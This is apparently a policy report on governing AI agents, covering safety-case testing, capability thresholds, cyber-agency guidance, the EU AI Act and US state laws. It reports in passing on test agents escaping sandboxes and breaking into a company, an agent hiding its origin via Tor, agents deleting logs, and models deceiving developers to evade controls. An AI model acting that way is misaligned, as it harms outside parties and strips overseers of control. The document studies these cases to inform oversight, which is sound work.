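Suppose a company wants the chance that its model makes an attempt and succeeds to be at most 1 in 100,000 per opportunity. If a weak model would succeed in only 1 in 10,000 attempts, the company has to show that the model tries less than one time in ten. By the rule given earlier, 29 independent trials without an attempt are enough for 95% confidence. If a stronger model would succeed one time in ten, the company has to show that it tries less than once in 10,000 opportunities, which takes about 30,000 trials without an attempt. Those trials also have to be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests. For the same acceptable risk, the company therefore needs about a thousand times as many trials for the stronger model.

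The argument has been getting weaker for at least a year. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from an earlier set of Claude models was very low, but its agreement already depended partly on the models' limited capabilities. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", which could invalidate a safety case between two scheduled reports. The case, like a permission for internet access, should therefore lapse as soon as a more capable model arrives.

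Anthropic also has to be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and this is getting harder. Its best task-based tests for AI research ability have *saturated*, meaning that models score so highly that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said that they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

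METR had much better access for that second review, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the material could help other AI developers move faster, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". OpenAI started a similar arrangement in November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Such access lets one more organisation check the developer's judgement, but the public still has to trust the assessor.

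### Whether to regulate the model or the configuration

The best reason to base thresholds on capability is that a developer can't test all of the thousands of different agents that may be built on a popular model. One assessment of the most the model can do covers all of them, as long as the testers used tools at least as good as those that users will add. Users add tools, often without telling anyone. The owner of the drafting assistant could give it a shell in an afternoon, and OpenClaw's owners could install any skill they found on ClawHub. If a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are public or stolen, the developer can't withdraw the model or control its configuration, so a judgement about the bare model may be the last one anyone can enforce.

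Developers can also assess a model's capabilities during development, when OpenAI's Critical threshold already applies and there are no customer configurations to review.

The same model can be safe in one configuration and dangerous in another, and the July incidents are hard to explain by capability alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run on Zero Energy, was one of the two main models in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not rated either model Critical. The agents had no cyber classifiers, a lot of time and a flawed package service through which they could cooperate. The comparison isn't exact, because a research prototype also took part and Hugging Face's network was not Zero Energy. Still, judging by the rating alone, GPT-6 Astra writing email drafts would have seemed more dangerous than 1,200 copies of a less capable model with a way out of their sandbox.

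The risk can also change when a model's capabilities don't. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate for one category of chemical and biological risk even though its models had not become more capable. It had found that a classifier, one of the protections around the models, had left a gap for eleven months.

Capability thresholds also stop distinguishing between models once all the leading ones have crossed them. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no level above Critical for cybersecurity. Astra's successors will presumably reach that level too, and the rating will then be the same whether an agent has access to a shell, a mailbox or no tools at all. In practice, OpenAI already goes beyond its framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different protections for three settings: sandboxes during research, alignment tests for internal use, and safeguards against misuse for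 products. Similarly, the company's rule on monitoring models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools takes account of both the model and what it can access.

A company that uses such models could combine the two in the same way. The model's capability would determine how strong the sandbox has to be and whether earlier test results still count. In a separate review, the company would decide whether a particular agent should have a shell or permission to email strangers. It would repeat that review whenever the model changed, which AISI failed to do in July, and whenever the agent gained a new tool, which the developers' frameworks mostly don't require of customers.

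### Proposals for a limit across the industry

In late 2026 the two companies began to discuss thresholds that would bind every leading developer. OpenAI had promised proposals for "pacing the frontier" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

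Their suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *pᵢ* at each of *N* positions, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers can calculate it for any model with little compute, and without having to decide which hacking targets count as well-protected.

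Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text.

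Kaplan's last objection is the most serious for agents. Some of OpenAI's training had already rewarded models for exploiting their environment. If a perplexity limit led developers to do more of that training, the measured number could stay low while agents became more likely to break out of a sandbox. The measure also doesn't account for memory, tools or permissions.

According to White, Amodei's essay of that week instead calls for legislation to limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, so that people remain involved in its development. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research accounted for most of the increase. A speed limit would give testers more time before a safety case based on limited capability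 expired. It would also require someone to measure the speed, and most of METR's evidence for its estimate remains confidential.

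## Government guidance and law

While developers set thresholds for their own models, governments advised organisations that use agents and passed laws for companies that build models. The advice covers access and oversight in detail but, unlike the laws, it is not binding. Most of the laws apply based on who developed a model or what a system is for, and few of their duties change when someone gives an agent a new tool.

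### Advice from six cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, ASD and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. Their main recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

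Taken literally, the recommended limit would rule out even the email assistant that only writes drafts, because a firm's inbox contains contracts and personal details. The agencies acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and infrastructure, so some organisations had already exceeded the limit when the guidance came out. The detailed advice on controls is more useful to them than the limit.

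The agencies sort the dangers into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Risk | Typical cause | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker compromises a scheduling component, and a support agent keeps relying on old permissions to reach customers' accounts |
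| Behaviour | The agent follows an instruction it should have questioned | An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them |
| Structural | Connected agents pass errors to one another | Agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept invented results as true |
| Accountability | Several agents each make part of a decision | A payment goes wrong and nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused it |

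In the patching scenario, the agent had permission to delete the logs but the insider did not. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them. A harness that checks only the agent's permissions would allow the deletion. The harness also has to check who made the request, as Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent does when it limits a session to the employee's permissions.

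### What the agencies ask for as access grows

ASD and its partners recommend increasing access and autonomy in stages. Organisations should keep evaluating the agent to decide when to expand its role and when to reduce it after a failure. The evaluations should cover different levels of autonomy and changes in the model, tools and resources. The email assistant, for example, might at first be allowed to write only to the firm's own staff, who are likely to report mistakes, and later to clients.

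The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, added practical questions when it publicised the guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that organisations should settle before deployment who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The NCSC considers an agent unready if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. An organisation can test monitoring and containment directly, but understanding is much harder to achieve with a language model, for the same reasons that make the military standard's code analysis impossible.

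The joint guidance calls for a person's approval before any high-impact action, such as a system reset, an outgoing network connection or the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Agents must not change their own privileges. If an agent requests the deletion of a log, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it.

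For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree, and for high-stakes actions they want a person's approval as well. Requiring agreement gives less protection when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If each of two agents wrongly approves 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only 1% of those actions. But if they run on the same model and read the same misleading document, the second may catch almost none of the dangerous actions that the first missed.

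The guidance has no numerical thresholds. Its staged approach depends on evaluations, yet the agencies concede that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". An organisation can therefore follow the advice and still not know how much evidence it needs before moving to the next stage. Srivastava's proposal to measure the effect of each control would help, but it is also untested.

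For now, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. This is sensible because a company can rehearse restoring a deleted record in an afternoon, but needs far more testing to show that an agent almost never deletes the wrong record.

### Britain's interim guidance

The incidents at AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI prompted more specific advice. On 4 August, the NCSC warned that recent cases of unauthorised and deceptive behaviour by models showed the need for stronger safeguards, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. On 20 August, the NCSC published interim guidance for organisations that build or run agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the agency was still developing formal guidance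 to replace the interim version.

Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, explains that an organisation should decide how much autonomy the task needs and how much risk it will accept before it chooses controls. A person can be in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants people to keep overseeing the agent, software to enforce limits on it, and a named person or group to be responsible for what it does.

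The NCSC treats a model's built-in safeguards as a baseline that attackers may get around. It advises organisations to add further controls if the consequences of failure would exceed what they can tolerate. This works as an assurance threshold, but each organisation sets its own tolerance. Before July, AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, so such a rule would not necessarily have changed its decision. The advice to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate might have helped more.

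Organisations should also write down which activities are out of scope, including "red lines" that the agent must never cross. The agent's instructions should state what it may do and when it must stop and ask. The NCSC warns that constraints can disappear during long tasks when the harness compresses the agent's context, which is what Yue believes happened to her instruction not to delete anything. The agency suggests repeating critical instructions, but warns against relying on prompts alone.

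Turner also reports that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours and allow night or weekend work only after their controls have proved effective. Few other thresholds are as easy to apply. The always-on email assistant, for example, would have to work well while its owner was awake before it could run overnight.

### How much network access to allow

According to Turner, the NCSC wants every agent to run in a sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine describes robust sandboxes as a measure for higher-risk deployments. The two accounts are compatible if every agent needs some isolation and riskier ones need more. For the riskiest work, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance, which is similar to what Keirstead proposed after OpenAI's test.

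The guidance also ranks network restrictions on a four-level scale. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes this scale for small businesses. The examples in the table come from cases discussed earlier.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | AISI's cyber tests in July |
| 2 | Approved destinations only | The sandboxed email assistant, which connects only to its mail account |
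| 3 | Only the service that runs the model | Anthropic's default since August for outside cyber tests with reduced safeguards |
| 4 | Nothing, because the model runs inside the sandbox | An open model on a disconnected machine |

Heaton argues that Level 2 stops even a read-only agent from leaking private data through web addresses. This holds only if no approved destination can pass information on. The email assistant's mail account and OpenAI's package service both could. A safety case for Level 2 therefore has to cover what each destination can do, as well as which destinations are approved.

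Level 3 has a similar weakness if the model's provider offers web search as part of the same service, because the agent could reach the web indirectly. Level 4 has no outside service to misuse, but the organisation has to run the model itself and check that no forgotten connection remains.

The NCSC proposes a second scale for how isolated the agent's computer is, from sharing a machine with other work to dedicated hardware. Because agents may find flaws in their own restrictions, it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of the settings of each layer. If a list of allowed destinations can't control an agent's internet access well enough, a proxy can hold any communication outside the agreed limits until a person approves it.

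### Tracing an agent and stopping it

The NCSC recommends that each agent have its own identity, separate from any person's account, and credentials that expire as soon as practical. If there is unusual activity, the organisation can then see which agent was responsible and disable only that one. The NCSC also wants logs that nobody can alter. The joint guidance from ASD and its partners similarly recommends denying agents write access to logs, since an agent that can edit its own record could remove evidence of a mistake.

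Outsiders also need to be able to trace an agent. The NCSC encourages organisations to use internet addresses that others can look up, and to add identifying details to the messages that agents send. Traceable connections might have helped Hugging Face identify OpenAI's agents sooner. But an agent can hide its origin, as one of AISI's agents did by using Tor, so the network has to attach the identification and block any other outbound route.

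The last requirement is an emergency stop. Stopping the agent's main program may not be enough. An agent calls its model to decide on each new step, so cutting that connection prevents it from planning further steps. But programs it has already started will keep running, like the two that Ash left on its owner's machine. Cutting network access as well keeps those programs from reaching anyone else, so the NCSC recommends controls for both connections. If the model runs inside the sandbox, the organisation must be able to shut down the whole machine.

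### The American standards initiative

In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led technical standards, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agent security and identity. NIST began by asking for comments on security threats to agents and on ways to identify agents and authorise their actions.

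Common standards for agent identity would make the NCSC's advice on tracing easier to follow, because a website could recognise agents from many companies. They would not specify how much evidence an agent needs before it may act. NIST's standards are also generally voluntary, unless a law or contract requires them.

### The EU AI Act: purpose first, autonomy second

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding law that bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. A system usually counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or acting as a safety component in a regulated product.

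Under the EU AI Act, an assistant that answers a firm's email would normally fall outside the high-risk category, even if it had shell access and ran all night. The same assistant would probably be high-risk if the firm used it to rank job applicants, even if it could only read CVs and write a list. The Act is meant to protect people's rights as well as their safety, and an unfair ranking can deprive someone of a job without the agent accessing any other system. But classifying systems by purpose misses the harm that an agent used for routine work can cause when it has too much access.

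Once a system is classed as high-risk, Article 14 requires human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Its overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Anthropic's trial with paid testers suggests that awareness won't be enough. The Act does not specify how many planted errors a reviewer should catch, so the people applying Article 14 will need a way to measure whether oversight works.

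The EU AI Act takes effect in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk duties, including Article 14, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

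A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of general-purpose models meet their duties. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. The code lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk that developers should consider, so it is broader than a test of the model alone. But the duty still falls on the developer, who has to predict how customers will use the model. A customer who later gives an agent shell access doesn't have to produce a new assessment under the code.

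The Act also largely excludes research and testing on a system before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. This distinction works if laboratory tests remain isolated. In 2026, tests that Anthropic and OpenAI intended to be isolated accidentally reached real companies, so the intended setting did not reliably indicate who could be harmed.

### Three American state laws

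California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and applies its most extensive requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the other two laws.

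| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

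These laws make some of the developers' promises enforceable. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, though it still decides most of what that framework requires. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, and this requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to regulating an agent's configuration.

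SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside tests designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injuries, so whether SB 53 required reporting it would depend on how officials read the deception provision.

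Illinois goes further towards assurance because its audits will let someone outside the company check the developer's claims. An audit's value depends on what the auditor can see and publish. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish in its voluntary October assessment.

All three laws apply to large developers. A hospital that connects a frontier model to its patient records takes on no duties under these laws, however much access it gives the agent.

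### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can also decide after an accident whether a company took enough care. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

OpenAI will probably find it harder to dispute foreseeability for the 7 July restart than for the original tests, because it had already seen agents take over the package service.

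If the suit succeeds, other developers will have a stronger reason to stop tests after a warning and to record why they resumed. Official guidance could also become more important, because a court may consider it when deciding what a careful company would have done. The NCSC's interim guidance came out after the attack, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI should have known in early July. The joint guidance from May had already recommended isolation, live monitoring and tests of whether agents could get around their safeguards.

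Lawsuits are limited as a form of assurance because they begin after someone has been harmed and may take years. They also need a defendant the victim can identify and who can afford to pay. California could easily identify OpenAI, but Shambaugh did not know who was running the agent that attacked him.

### The person running an agent at home

Suppose someone in California or the EU installs OpenClaw on a personal computer, connects it to email and leaves it running overnight with shell access. The table shows how the rules above would normally apply.

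| Rules | Duty for the home user |
|---|---|
| Joint guidance and NCSC guidance | None, and both mainly address organisations |
| NIST's standards initiative | None |
| EU AI Act | None as a user, if the activity is purely personal |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | None, because the user is not a large developer |

The EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The exemption would probably cover someone whose agent sorts family emails, but not the owner of a small firm who uses one for work. That owner would still have few duties under the Act unless the agent did something like screening job applicants.

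The gap also applies to others who shape the home agent. OpenClaw's maintainers did not train a frontier model, and the EU Act largely exempts free and open-source systems unless someone supplies them for a high-risk or banned use, or they fall under its transparency rules. A volunteer who publishes a skill on ClawHub is in much the same position. The model's developer may have duties, but those concern the model and don't require the developer to check what the owner has connected. If the owner chooses a small open model, there may be no large developer involved.

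Ordinary law still applies to the home user. Depending on the country and the facts, a user whose agent publishes a false accusation might be sued for defamation, and carelessness that causes damage might count as negligence. Laws against hacking are harder to apply because they usually require intent or knowledge, and an owner who was asleep when the agent acted may have had neither. None of these laws requires the owner to test the agent before switching it on.

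There are good reasons not to demand a safety case from every hobbyist, since most could not write one and officials could not inspect millions of home computers. Shambaugh's proposed duty to make agents traceable to their owners would be lighter, and websites could enforce part of it by refusing posts from agents that don't identify themselves.
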